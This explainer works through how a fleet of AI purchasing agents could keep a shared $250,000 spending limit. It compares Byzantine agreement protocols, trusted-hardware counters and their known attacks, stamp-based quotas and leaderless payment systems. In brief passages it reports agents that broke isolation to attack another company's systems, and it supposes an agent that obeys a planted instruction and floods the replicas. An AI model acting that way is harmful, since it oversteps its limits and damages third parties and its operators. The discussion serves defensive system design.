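
Kleppmann and Howard extend the result to dishonest replicas. They show that honest replicas can preserve a set of rules despite any number of Byzantine replicas if and only if the honest replicas' transactions are invariant-confluent for every rule. The theorem covers systems that can keep working when one replica is unreachable. They assume that nobody can forge signatures and that honest replicas can reach each other without going through dishonest ones.

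The proof that a spending cap fails uses the same two purchases. Suppose the two replicas handling them are honest and all the others are Byzantine. The network delays messages between the honest replicas, so neither receives the other's purchase. Each must be able to proceed with one replica unreachable, so it can't wait for the other honest one. It can consult the Byzantine replicas, but they conceal the conflict, and both purchases go ahead. When the delayed messages arrive, each honest replica has to apply the other's purchase, which brings the total to $270,000.

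The company could avoid this outcome by making every replica wait for all the others. The two honest replicas would then receive each other's messages directly, but a single crashed replica could stop all purchases.

No number of dishonest replicas can break a rule that passes the test, so one party gains nothing by creating a thousand false identities. Adding signed entries to a shared log passes the test, for example. Honest replicas can eventually all hold the same entries, including any conflicting ones that a dishonest replica sent to different replicas.

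A system can also require agreement among its replicas for only some operations. Kleppmann and Howard suggest that an auction could collect bids without agreement and require it only to choose the winner. The purchasing fleet could likewise collect receipts and confirmed refunds at any replica and require agreement only to approve new orders.

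## When is Byzantine agreement needed, and what does it cost?

The resources needed for replicas to agree on each order depend on whether some of them might send false information. The company can usually tell from who runs them. If it runs all the replicas and agents can only send them requests, crash-tolerant replicas are enough, even if every agent sends false information.

Suppose the replicas offer agents a single operation, "reserve c dollars", which succeeds only if confirmed spending, open reservations and c add up to at most $250,000. A lying agent can request the wrong amount, but it can't make an honest replica skip this check. Castro and Liskov point out in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) that no number of faulty clients can break an invariant that the service's operations preserve. Their system also tolerates lying replicas, but the argument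 about clients holds even when replicas can only crash.

The replicas should not let agents read the total and write back a new one, because the limit would then depend on every agent adding correctly, and one lying agent could write a total of zero. The replicas must also authenticate requests, so that no agent can reserve money in another's name.

| Who runs the replicas | Who may lie | What the replicas must tolerate |
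| --- | --- | --- |
| The company, on servers that agents can't get into | Agents, as clients | Crashes |
| The company, on servers that agents or intruders might take over | Clients and some replicas | Byzantine faults |
| The agents themselves | Clients and some replicas | Byzantine faults |
| Several companies that distrust each other | Clients and other companies' replicas | Byzantine faults |

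### Should a company trust its own servers?

Castro and Liskov favor wide use of Byzantine designs. They argue that attacks, operator mistakes and software errors are common causes of failure and can make any server behave arbitrarily, even one its owner trusts. AI agents strengthen this argument. In the Hugging Face incident, agents meant to work in isolation attacked another company's systems, so an agent that starts out as a client may not remain one.

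A blog post about their original paper, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015), agrees that companies can no longer rely on a secure perimeter around undefended servers. But it calls the price of Byzantine replication steep, and compares using it to adding security to the front door of a house whose windows are all open.

The purchasing fleet has such a window. Its gateway holds the supplier logins, so an intruder who controls the gateway can place orders without checking the ledger, whether the ledger runs on one machine or four. Byzantine replication would close this window only if suppliers or the bank refused any payment without signed approvals from enough replicas.

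The alternative is to keep the trusted part small and protect it well. Muruaga treats agents, tools and retrieved documents as untrusted, but assumes an attacker can't compromise the identity provider, the gateway, the policy settings, the approval service or the audit log. Under that assumption, authorising a request took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an idle machine.

For a single company, protecting the gateway is probably a better use of money than a Byzantine ledger. But when several companies share a limit, whichever one runs the gateway could favour its own agents, so they need either an outside operator they all trust or replicas that tolerate false messages from each other.

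### Why 2f + 1 and 3f + 1?

Suppose there are n replicas and up to f of them may fail. The system can't wait for more than n − f answers, because the other f may never arrive. A quorum, the set of replicas whose joint answer counts, therefore has n − f members. Two quorums have 2(n − f) places between them but only n replicas to fill them, so the number of replicas that belong to both is at least

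2(n − f) − n = n − 2f.

If replicas can only crash, one shared replica is enough, because it took part in the earlier decision and reports it correctly when the next request comes. This requires n − 2f ≥ 1, or n ≥ 2f + 1.

If replicas can lie, up to f of the shared ones may deny the earlier decision, so the two quorums must share at least f + 1 replicas to guarantee that at least one shared replica is honest. This requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

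| Faults tolerated (f) | Crash: replicas | Crash: quorum | Crash: overlap | Byzantine: replicas | Byzantine: quorum | Byzantine: overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

For example, suppose the fleet has spent $200,000 and one of three replicas, B, gives false answers. Replicas A and B approve a $50,000 order. Another agent then asks B and C. C has no record of the first order and B omits it, so they approve another $50,000 and spending reaches $300,000. With four replicas and quorums of three, any two quorums share at least two replicas, so at least one of the shared replicas is honest and has a record of the first order.

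A fifth or sixth replica doesn't help, because tolerating a second liar takes seven. The extra machines only add messages.

The bound normally applies to the system's whole lifetime, so an attacker could eventually exceed it by taking over one replica this month and another next month. Castro and Liskov's system periodically restores every replica to a good state, even if nobody suspects it is faulty. The system can then tolerate any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas are faulty within any short window, which can be a few minutes.

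### One reservation in PBFT

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) introduced the PBFT protocol. One replica, the primary, proposes an order for the requests, and the others, called backups, check it. Suppose there are four replicas, spending stands at $200,000, and the gateway requests a $15,000 reservation for an agent.

1. Request. The gateway signs the request and sends it to the primary (1 message).
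2. Pre-prepare. The primary gives the request the next free number, say 12, and sends this assignment to the three backups (3 messages).
3. Prepare. Each backup checks that it hasn't accepted a different request as number 12, and then tells all the other replicas that it accepts this one (9 messages). A replica moves on when it has the primary's proposal and matching messages from two backups, which may include its own.
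4. Commit. Each replica tells the other three that it is ready (12 messages). When a replica has three such messages, including its own, and has carried out requests 1 to 11, it checks the limit and reserves the $15,000.
5. Reply. All four replicas send the result to the gateway (4 messages). The gateway acts when two replies match, because at most one replica is lying.

This adds up to 29 messages. With n replicas, the total is 2n² − n + 1, so it grows roughly with the square of n.

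The prepare phase guards against a primary that equivocates. Suppose only $15,000 is left and two agents request all of it. A dishonest primary proposes the first agent's request as number 12 to backups 1 and 2, and the second agent's request as number 12 to backup 3. Backups 1 and 2 proceed because they have accepted the same request. Backup 3 can't proceed because no other backup has accepted the request it received. The primary therefore can't get both reservations approved as number 12.

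The commit phase preserves the decision if the primary changes. When the primary stalls, the backups' timers expire and the next replica in a fixed rotation takes over. If any honest replica has carried out the first agent's reservation, at least two honest replicas hold proof that it was assigned number 12. The new primary must collect reports from three of the four replicas, so at least one report includes that proof and the new primary must keep the number. With f faulty replicas, the rotation reaches an honest primary after at most f faulty ones.

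PBFT requires replicas to be deterministic, so the same requests in the same order must always produce the same result. This complicates reservations that expire after thirty minutes. If each replica used its own clock, one might release the $15,000 just before the next request and another just after it. The replicas therefore have to agree on the time too. In one version, the primary collects clock readings from 2f + 1 replicas, and all replicas use the median. With at most f faulty replicas, the median always falls within the range of the honest readings.

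### Raft and HotStuff

Raft is a widely used protocol for replicas that fail only by crashing. A leader sends each request to its followers, waits until a majority of the replicas has stored it, executes it and replies to the client. With three replicas, this takes six messages. The followers never compare what the leader told them. *T-RBFT* (2026) explains that a Byzantine leader can therefore alter a transaction or send different versions to different followers.

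HotStuff tolerates Byzantine faults with the same number of replicas as PBFT, but the replicas send their votes only to the leader. The leader combines 2f + 1 votes into a certificate and sends it to all the replicas. The number of messages therefore grows in proportion to the number of replicas rather than its square. But each request goes through three rounds of voting, so a reply takes nine message delays, compared with five in PBFT and four in Raft.

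The next table counts the messages for a single request when nothing goes wrong. It uses HotStuff's basic version and leaves out the messages that start a new round.

| Faults tolerated (f) | Raft | PBFT | HotStuff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 29 | 26 |
| 2 | 10 | 92 | 50 |
| 3 | 14 | 191 | 74 |

In practice, systems run the protocol once for a whole batch of requests. The purchasing fleet wouldn't need batching, because it places only about 25 orders on an ordinary day. Each order takes a reservation and a confirmation, so PBFT with four replicas would send about 1,450 messages a day.

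### Measured speed

*Adaptive Switching Between Leader-Based and Leaderless BFT Protocols* (2026) compares four Byzantine protocols under loads of 50 to 300 kilobytes per second. PBFT had the lowest latency with four replicas, at 15–20 milliseconds, but was much slower than the others with ten. FIN and Dumbo, in the table below, work without a leader.

| Protocol, with ten replicas | Latency | Throughput |
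| --- | --- | --- |
| HotStuff | 40–55 ms | More than 145 KB/s |
| FIN | 56–71 ms | About 125 KB/s |
| Dumbo | 65–85 ms | 110 KB/s |
| PBFT | 179–2,257 ms | 43 KB/s |

PBFT's throughput was below even the lightest load, so much of its delay was probably time that requests spent waiting in a queue.

HotStuff isn't always this fast. In another experiment in the same study, its latency was 0.56 seconds. *DispersedBFT* (2026) reports at least 4.3 seconds for HotStuff-based protocols in one test. It explains that such protocols often use large batches to make up for network delays, which improves throughput but makes individual requests wait. Because latency varies so much, a company should measure a protocol at its own load and batch size before choosing one.

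Comparisons of crash-fault and Byzantine protocols give different results. *TRM-Raft* (2026) reports that Raft, a crash-fault protocol, had significantly higher throughput than PBFT, a Byzantine protocol, at loads of up to 10,000 transactions. In *Fully Decentralised Consensus for Extreme-scale Blockchain* (2025), the two had nearly the same throughput, although PBFT had the highest communication overhead of the protocols compared. Both results can be right, because extra messages reduce throughput only once the network or the processors are busy.

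Throughput can also be misleading. *QUANTAS 2 An Abstract, Concrete and Byzantine Simulator* (2026) reports a simulation in which PBFT committed 166 values with no lying replicas and 134 with six. With more than seven, throughput rose sharply because PBFT's defences had failed. Raft slowed gradually as replicas crashed and stopped completely at ten crashes. An operator would notice that Raft had stopped, but the broken PBFT system would look healthy on a dashboard that showed only throughput.

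Agreement also takes up a smaller share of the total time when requests take longer to carry out. In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) measured PBFT at almost 62,000 empty requests per second, or about 16 microseconds each. If carrying out a request takes another 100 microseconds, throughput drops to about 8,600 requests per second. Doubling the time spent on agreement would then reduce throughput by only 12%. Castro and Liskov found in 1999 that a file system replicated with PBFT was only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. In their 2002 tests, the replicated system ranged from 2% faster to 24% slower.

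A purchasing agent may wait several seconds for a language model or a supplier's website, so a few dozen milliseconds for agreement hardly matter. The expense of the replicas is likely to matter more. Veronese, Correia and colleagues point out in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that a replica costs far more than its hardware. If all the replicas have the same vulnerability, an attacker can take over all of them with little more effort than taking over one. They therefore need different operating systems and software, and somebody has to develop, buy and maintain each version. Castro and Liskov also suggest putting the replicas in different places and having different people administer them.

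### Performance under attack

A protocol can keep its records correct during an attack and still become unusable. In 2009, Clement and colleagues used a cluster with a one-gigabit network to test systems set up to tolerate one faulty replica. A single faulty client cut PBFT's throughput from 61,710 requests per second to zero.

The attack exploited message authentication codes, which are faster than signatures. A client attaches a separate code for each replica, and each replica can check only its own. The faulty client sent a valid code for the primary and invalid ones for the backups. The primary accepted the request, but the backups couldn't verify it, so they repeatedly replaced the primary. In theory, PBFT should have made some progress between replacements, but the researchers never saw the experiment finish.

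A dishonest primary can also slow the system by delaying each proposal slightly, but not long enough for the backups to replace the primary. The table shows the effect in requests per second. Zyzzyva is a faster protocol related to PBFT that executes requests before the replicas agree on their order, and Aardvark is Clement and colleagues' own design.

| Delay added by the primary | PBFT | Zyzzyva | Aardvark |
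| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61,710 | 65,999 | 38,667 |
| 1 ms | 5,041 | 27,776 | 38,542 |
| 10 ms | 4,853 | 5,029 | 37,340 |
| 100 ms | 1,097 | Crashed | 37,903 |

Aardvark gives up some speed in normal operation for more predictable performance. Clients sign their requests so that all replicas agree on whether a request is genuine. Signing accounts for most of the lost speed, since Aardvark handled 57,405 requests per second without it. The replicas also replace a primary when its throughput falls below a rising minimum. Separate network cards for clients and for each of the other replicas keep a flood of client messages from blocking the replicas' own traffic. Under such a flood, PBFT and Zyzzyva crashed, while Aardvark still handled 7,873 requests per second.

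Some of these failures came from incomplete prototypes, but the slowdown caused by a delaying primary followed from PBFT's design. *Prime* (Amir, Coan and colleagues, 2009) describes the same weakness and argues that safety and liveness are too weak as criteria, because a system can satisfy both while making progress extremely slowly.

A slow leader can still delay Byzantine agreement. In *Adaptive Switching Between Leader-Based and Leaderless BFT Protocols*, HotStuff's latency rose from 0.56 to 9.90 seconds when the leader's delay reached 400 milliseconds. FIN, which has no leader, stayed at 3.0–3.2 seconds. A system that started with HotStuff and switched to FIN when it detected the delay averaged 3.81 seconds.

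A drop to 1,097 requests per second wouldn't noticeably affect the purchasing fleet. At zero, the spending limit would still hold, but no agent could buy anything. Since agents are the clients, one agent that follows a planted instruction could be the faulty client. The company can reduce this risk by letting only the gateway communicate with the replicas and by limiting how many requests the gateway accepts from each agent.

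### A counter that can't repeat itself

Byzantine agreement needs the additional f replicas because a faulty replica can send conflicting messages to different parties. Veronese and colleagues prevent this with a small tamperproof component in each server that holds a counter and a secret key. For each protocol message the server sends, the component raises the counter by one and issues a certificate that ties the new value to that message. It never uses the same value twice, even if an attacker controls the rest of the server.

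Suppose a dishonest primary again tries to promise the last $15,000 to two agents. The component issues a certificate with value 12 for the first agent's request and one with value 13 for the second's. If the primary sends a backup only the second message, the backup will detect that number 12 is missing and wait for it. The primary can still send nothing at all, so the replicas need a way to replace it.

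With this restriction, two quorums need to share only one replica, even if it is faulty, because it can't send them conflicting messages with the same number. MinBFT, the protocol Veronese and colleagues built on this counter, therefore needs only 2f + 1 replicas, as many as Raft. MinBFT has four message delays instead of PBFT's five. With f = 1, a reservation takes 12 messages: three to deliver the request to all replicas, two for the primary's proposal, four for the backups' commits and three for the replies.

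More recent designs also gain speed from trusted hardware. In *Breaking Fault Lines* (2026), one such protocol, Chained-Raftel, had more than five times HotStuff's throughput and 81% lower latency on a local network. Its simpler version, Raftel, had 61% lower latency than HotStuff across a wide-area network. HotStuff reached at most 7,000 transactions per second, partly because it needs more replicas and larger quorums.

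Veronese and colleagues acknowledge that the tamperproof component adds a point of failure. If the component is simple and well designed, they consider this a disadvantage only where an attacker has physical access to a replica. A counter is about as simple as such a component can be, and it can run on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in many ordinary computers.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

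Many newer designs use trusted execution environments, or enclaves, instead of a dedicated chip. These are protected areas of a server's main processor that are meant to keep a program safe even from the server's owner. Before other machines trust an enclave, they ask for an attestation, which is a report, signed with a key in the processor, that states which program is running. An attacker who can forge these reports can run a fake counter that gives two messages the same number. Several recent attacks make this possible or threaten the counter in other ways.

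Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover a key for signing attestations from a server whose security status was fully up to date. With the key, they could sign reports for Intel's SGX and TDX enclaves without running any enclave. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

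The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of current processors with an update. A company that rents its servers from a cloud provider it trusts may accept this risk. The risk is serious when several companies share a limit and each keeps a replica in its own building, because each has physical access to its own machine. Such companies also have the strongest reason to use Byzantine agreement. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these companies accept only processors known to be in secure locations.

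Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software, without physical access, to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An attacker who controls the host and can replace its firmware can then forge attestation reports for any firmware version, so updates don't restore trust. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan.

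An attacker may also leave the enclave intact and start a second copy. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 proposals that use SGX and found roughly 20% vulnerable to cloning. Some of the vulnerable proposals used counters that only count upwards, which protect against restoring an old state but not against cloning. If a replica's message counter existed only in enclave memory, two copies of the enclave could both issue number 12.

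None of these attacks targets a simple counter on a separate security chip, so they don't refute MinBFT's original design. But they show how heavily a system with only 2f + 1 replicas depends on its trusted hardware. With three replicas, two quorums may have only one machine in common. If that machine's owner can forge its certificates, they can make the two quorums approve conflicting orders. The same owner couldn't do this in a system with four replicas and no trusted hardware.

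### What agreement leaves open

Even a perfect Byzantine protocol only ensures that the replicas process the same requests in the same order, not that the order is fair. If $15,000 is left and two agents request it, the primary decides whose request comes first, and a malicious primary can favour an accomplice without sending any false messages. Aardvark's replicas replace the primary if a request is still waiting after the primary has put two requests from another client ahead of it. That limits how long a primary can delay a client's request, but it can't recover money that has already gone to someone else.

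Agreement doesn't keep the ledger private either. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty replica may leak any data it holds, and each additional replica is another place where data can leak. Companies that share a ledger could encrypt their suppliers' names, but the replicas have to read the amounts to add them up, so a company that runs a replica would see how much each of its competitors spends.

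Agreement also cannot establish that a reported amount is true. PBFT's replicas can reject a false value from the primary only if they can detect the error from data they already hold. They can reject a reservation that exceeds the limit, because every replica stores the total, but not an understated invoice amount, because no replica has received the invoice. Increasing the number of replicas from four to ten would not stop the false amount from being recorded, but it would increase the number of messages from 29 to 191.

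## Can a limit hold against dishonest parties without Byzantine agreement?

A shared limit doesn't always require replicas to agree on one order for all requests, as they do in a protocol like PBFT. If a small overshoot is acceptable, machines that don't trust each other can check spending without agreeing on anything. If every part of the budget has a single owner, the limit can hold with no overshoot, because only the owner can make conflicting spends from its part.

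### Stamps for email

The most fully worked-out system that accepts some overshoot of its limit was built against spam. *Distributed Quota Enforcement for Spam Control* (Walfish, Zamfirescu and colleagues, 2006) describes DQE, which gives each email sender a daily quota of digital stamps. Spammers need to send enormous volumes of email to make a profit, so they would soon run out of stamps, and DQE doesn't have to judge what an email says.

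A sender creates a pair of keys and gives the public key to a quota allocator, a trusted organisation that decides how many emails each sender may send. The allocator signs a certificate that contains the public key, an expiry date and the daily quota. The certificate lasts a year, so the allocator plays no part in sending individual emails.

Senders make their own stamps. A stamp consists of the certificate and a signed pair of numbers (i, t), where t is the day and i runs from 1 to the quota. With a quota of 100, anyone can see that stamp 101 is invalid, but nothing in stamp 7 shows whether the sender has already used it on another email. The receiving mail server must check this with a group of storage machines, called nodes, that record used stamps.

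The nodes never see a stamp. They work with its hash, H(stamp), called the fingerprint, and with the hash of the fingerprint, H(H(stamp)), called the postmark. When an email arrives, the check has four steps:

1. The mail server checks the stamp's number, day and signatures.
2. It sends a TEST request with the postmark to any node, which acts as the portal for this request.
3. The postmark determines r nodes that might hold the record, in effect a random selection. The portal asks them in turn for the matching fingerprint. If one of them returns it, the stamp is used, and the mail server treats the email as spam.
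4. If none of them does, the portal answers "not found". The mail server accepts the email and sends a SET request with the fingerprint. The portal keeps a copy and stores another on one of the r nodes, chosen at random.

Replicated storage usually writes r copies and reads one. DQE does the reverse to save space. Its nodes don't track which other nodes are running, don't replace lost copies and don't agree on an order of requests.

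### Why a storage node's lies amount to silence

A dishonest node can make a fresh stamp look used only by answering a TEST with a value whose hash is the postmark. The fingerprint is such a value, but the node can't calculate it from the postmark because the hash function is hard to invert. The node can have the fingerprint only if somebody has already sent it. A dishonest node therefore can't block an honest sender's email.

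A node can also falsely report that it doesn't have a fingerprint it stored. A crashed node has the same effect, because the portal waits a few seconds and then counts a missing answer as "not found". A Byzantine fault in a storage node is therefore no worse than a crash. Walfish and colleagues conclude that the system needed no extra mechanism to handle nodes that don't trust each other.

The argument doesn't cover the portal. A dishonest portal can answer "not found" to every TEST without asking any other node, which lets every reused stamp past the mail servers that rely on it. Walfish and colleagues suggest that a mail server pick portals at random, ask several of them, or switch portals when it receives a lot of spam with apparently fresh stamps.

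### How many times can a stamp be used?

Let n be the number of nodes and p the fraction that fail during the two days for which a stamp matters. Suppose a spammer tries to reuse each stamp forever. Every successful use stores the stamp's fingerprint on one of its r assigned nodes. Once the fingerprint is on a node that doesn't fail, any honest portal will find it.

The first use always succeeds. With probability p, the fingerprint lands on a bad node and the stamp still works. The spammer then gets r/(r − 1) more uses on average before a fingerprint reaches a different assigned node, since some go to the same bad node again. That node may also be bad, and so on. With r = 3, the expected number of uses is at most

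1 + (3/2)p + 3p² + p³ × (n − 5.5).

The last term covers the case in which all three nodes are bad. The stamp then works once at each portal, because an honest portal recognises its own copy. For any r, and p below one half, Walfish and colleagues simplify the bound to

1/(1 − 2p) + n·pʳ.

The paper sets r so that the second term is about p, which takes five assigned nodes when there are 8,000 nodes and p = 0.1. The bound is then 1.25 + 0.1 = 1.35, which the paper approximates as 1 + 3p, or 1.3. A determined spammer could therefore send about 30% more than its quota on average.

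The bound worsens quickly as more nodes fail, from 1.87 at p = 0.2 to 2.8 at p = 0.3, and it gives no guarantee once half the nodes are bad.

### Forty nodes and 100 billion emails

Walfish and colleagues tested the bound on forty nodes, of which between six and ten were bad. Each stamp had three assigned nodes. The bad nodes were down throughout in one version of the test, and alternated between 45 seconds down and 45 seconds up in another. Test programs tried to use each of 843,750 stamps 32 times within half an hour. With eight nodes down, a stamp worked fewer than 1.5 times on average, below the calculated bound of 1.63.

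The bad nodes in the experiment only crashed, so the claim that DQE also tolerates lying nodes depends on the hash argument, which is sound for storage nodes. The experiment provides no evidence about dishonest portals.

The target was 100 billion emails a day, somewhat more than the world's volume in 2006. If 65% of them are spam and each reused stamp requires one disk read, the nodes must perform 65 billion reads a day. One node managed 400 reads per second, so the system needs 1,881 nodes at average load. The researchers' own mail server peaked at four times its average load, which would raise the number to about 8,000. They expect global traffic to be smoother and estimate that "a few thousand" machines would be enough.

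### What DQE still has to trust

The quota allocators are part of DQE's trusted base. If an allocator gives one spammer a thousand certificates, the spammer gets a thousand quotas, so DQE leaves the problem of Sybil identities to the allocators.

DQE also trusts whoever decides which machines are nodes. This party, which Walfish and colleagues call the bunker, gives each node a random identifier and publishes a signed list of members, for example daily. Without the bunker, an attacker could add its own machines until p was large. Nodes accept only a few changes to the list per day, which limits the damage if someone takes over the bunker.

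The mail servers must check stamps and report them. They have good reason to, because otherwise their own users get the spam. A compromised mail relay can also steal fresh stamps from other people's emails and use them on its own.

The tested DQE software lacked some planned defences, including limits on how many requests nodes may send each other. Several people had used it for their own email for over six months, but this gave little experience of DQE under real attack.

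### One owner, no agreement

DQE avoids agreement by accepting some reuse. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) examines when a payment system can prevent all overspending without agreement. It uses the consensus number, a standard way to rank shared objects. An object's consensus number is the largest number of processes that can reach agreement using only such objects and ordinary shared memory. A consensus number of 1 means that the object does not help processes reach agreement.

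"The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency" proves that an account from which only one process may withdraw has consensus number 1 and can be built without any agreement protocol. An account from which k processes may withdraw has consensus number k.

The reason is clearest when an account has a single owner. All withdrawals come from one process, which orders them itself, so two replicas can't unknowingly approve conflicting ones. Everyone else can only deposit money. If an agent's slightly outdated records show a balance of $5,000, any missing deposits can only make the true balance higher, so a $5,000 withdrawal is still safe.

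Guerraoui and colleagues showed that shared accounts are harder by using one to choose a winner among its owners. Suppose three agents share an account that holds $6,000. Agent 1 tries to withdraw $5,000, agent 2 tries $4,000 and agent 3 tries $3,000. Any two of these amounts add up to at least $7,000, so only the first withdrawal succeeds. The remaining balance is then $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, and everyone can work out from it which agent won. Any system that runs such an account correctly therefore gets three agents to agree on a winner, so it can't always avoid agreement. They also proved that agreement among the account's k owners is enough, so the rest of the system doesn't have to take part.

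### Stopping a double payment

These proofs assume that processes fail only by crashing. To handle dishonest processes, Guerraoui and colleagues use reliable broadcast, which ensures that if one honest process accepts a message, every honest process eventually accepts the same message. They combine this with numbered withdrawals, so honest processes accept at most one withdrawal per number from each owner.

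Broadcast is easier than agreement because it doesn't have to finish when the sender is dishonest. It works however long messages take, provided they eventually arrive. No deterministic agreement protocol is guaranteed to finish under those conditions if even one participant may crash.

Baudet, Danezis and Sonnino (2020), in *FastPay*, built a payment system on a slightly weaker form of broadcast. It has 3f + 1 servers, called authorities, which tolerate up to f Byzantine ones among them and never communicate with each other. With four authorities, an agent pays a supplier $5,000 as follows:

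1. The agent signs an order that states the recipient, the amount and the agent's next sequence number, say 7, and sends it to all four authorities.
2. Each authority checks the signature, the number and the balance, and checks that the agent has no other order pending. It records the order as pending and returns its own signature.
3. The agent combines three of these signatures into a certificate and shows it to the supplier. The payment is now final.
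4. The agent or the supplier sends the certificate to the authorities. Each one deducts $5,000, clears the pending order and moves on to number 8.

Suppose a dishonest agent with only $5,000 signs two orders, both numbered 7, to two different suppliers, and authority 4 dishonestly signs both. Authorities 1 and 2 sign the first order, giving it three signatures, and authority 3 signs the second, giving it two. The agent can't get both orders certified because any two quorums share an honest authority, as in PBFT, which signs only one order per number.

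Now suppose all four authorities are honest, but two sign one order and two sign the other. Neither order can get the third signature it needs for a certificate, so the agent's money is stuck. PBFT would have chosen one of the orders. Losing access to the money is a reasonable punishment for cheating, but it can also happen to a careless agent. For example, an agent might sign order 7, crash, restart and sign a new order 7 with a corrected price. The FastPay client guards against this by storing the last order it signed. Anyone can also retrieve an honest agent's unfinished order from an authority and complete the payment.

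### Speed without a leader

FastPay avoids Byzantine agreement, and a payment takes 16 messages between the agent and four authorities. A PBFT request with four servers takes 29. With ten servers, the totals are 40 and 191. Both protocols need the same number of servers.

Baudet and colleagues measured FastPay at about 80,000 payments per second with twenty authorities and a peak of 160,000 with four. With the authorities in Stockholm, collecting their signatures took about 50 milliseconds from the United Kingdom and less than 200 from the west coast of the United States. With ten authorities, the average was 43 milliseconds when all were running and 47 when three were down. FastPay has no leader that could slow it down by being dishonest or need replacing after a crash. The researchers describe these as best-case results. The authorities kept all data in memory, the throughput tests used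 a local network interface, and the latency tests ran under light load.

Guerraoui and colleagues report a smaller advantage. In a preliminary test with up to 100 processes, their broadcast-based system had 1.5 to 6 times the throughput of a consensus-based one. *An overview of the efficiency and censorship-resistance guarantees of widely-used consensus protocols* (2025) reports that Astro, a similar payment system, handles about 5,000 payments per second.

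The overview identifies only one such system in production that handles payments and other objects, a version of FastPay in the Sui blockchain. Sui combines it with a consensus protocol, partly because even honest users can lock their accounts through faulty settings. Another reason is that authorities without consensus can't easily agree on a checkpoint, a common snapshot of all balances that would let them discard old certificates. Baudet and colleagues had already named checkpoints and replacing authorities as weaknesses.

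*Stingray* (2025) modifies Sui, using bounded counters to let several transactions draw on one balance at once. It was about as fast as unmodified Sui when transactions didn't compete. *Pod* (2025) measured how long a transaction took to get from a client on one continent to a client on another. With 1,000 replicas around the world, confirmation took 375 milliseconds on average when a fifth of them could be Byzantine, and 138 milliseconds when a third could only omit messages. Pod needs at least 5f + 1 replicas to tolerate f Byzantine ones.

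### Three designs for the purchasing fleet

The company could open fifty single-owner accounts with $5,000 in each and have the gateway place an order only when it receives a certificate for the full price. An agent then couldn't spend its slice twice, pass on money it has already spent or invent a larger starting balance, all of which are possible when the slices are designed only for crashes.

Agents can still transfer unspent money to each other, but the owner has to sign. A crashed agent can't sign, so its money stays where it is, much as it would with unsigned slices. A daily limit adds another difficulty because unspent money should expire at midnight, but Baudet and colleagues' proofs that payments eventually go through assume that a valid order stays valid. The gateway would therefore have to refuse the previous day's certificates, even if that occasionally blocks an order that an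 agent signed in time.

Pooling the $250,000 in one account leaves no money stranded in individual agents' accounts, but all fifty agents then own the pool. In Guerraoui and colleagues' design, an account's owners run a small Byzantine agreement service among themselves to number its withdrawals. With fifty agents, the service works if at most sixteen are faulty. If more are faulty, the account may stop working, but it can't be overspent, because the other participants in the system accept only one withdrawal per number. The company could instead give the gateway sole control of the pool, which removes the need for agreement, but then nobody can buy while the gateway is down.

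The owners of a shared account don't have to agree on every order. *CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh and Kuznetsov, 2022) lets withdrawals proceed in parallel as long as the balance covers all of them. The owners may need consensus only when concurrent withdrawals could overspend the account. If the fleet has spent $100,000, two simultaneous $15,000 orders can both go ahead. At $230,000, only one of them fits, and the agents have to settle which. They would rarely need to agree on an ordinary day but often would after a price alert, when a delay is most inconvenient.

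Stamps require no agreement. Suppose the company issues 250 stamps a day, each worth $1,000, and agents can give them to each other. An order for $15,000 takes fifteen stamps. If every agent tries to cheat and a tenth of the nodes are bad, the fleet can spend about $325,000 a day on average instead of $250,000.

DQE would need several changes for this purpose:

- DQE accepts yesterday's stamps as well as today's, because emails can arrive late. In the fleet, this would allow $500,000 of spending in one day even if nobody reused a stamp.
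- Each stamp number must have only one possible valid signature. Otherwise, an agent could sign number 7 twice, and the two versions would have different fingerprints and count as two stamps.
- The gateway or the bank should check the stamps, not the supplier. A mail server loses when it accepts a reused stamp, whereas a supplier makes another sale.

The table compares these designs with the two kinds of shared ledger. In every case, the gateway or the bank must also refuse purchases that lack the required approval, and someone trustworthy must set the budget and issue the agents' credentials.

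| Design | Type of limit | Other trusted components | Coordination for each order | Effect of collusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central ledger with reservations | Hard | The ledger server | One exchange to reserve and one to confirm | Colluding agents can use up the budget but not exceed it |
| Ledger with Byzantine agreement | Hard | More than two-thirds of the replicas | Several rounds among all replicas | The same, even if up to f replicas join in |
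| Signed single-owner slices | Hard | More than two-thirds of the authorities | Two exchanges between the agent and the authorities | Agents can combine their slices but not exceed the sum, and an agent that signs conflicting orders may lock its slice |
| Pooled account with many owners | Hard | More than two-thirds of the participants that accept withdrawals | A broadcast, plus agreement among the owners when orders could conflict | Colluding owners can block the account but not overspend it |
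| Stamps | Soft, about 1.3 times the quota on average at p = 0.1 | The list of nodes and the portals | One TEST that asks up to r nodes, and one SET | Colluding nodes raise p and with it the overshoot |

### Why 30% may suit email but not payments

An extra spam email wastes a few seconds of somebody's time. DQE only has to make spam unprofitable, which doesn't require stopping every reused stamp. If each stamp works 1.3 times on average, the allocators can keep the cost per email the same by raising the stamp's price by 30%. Walfish and colleagues could therefore treat lost records as a minor problem.

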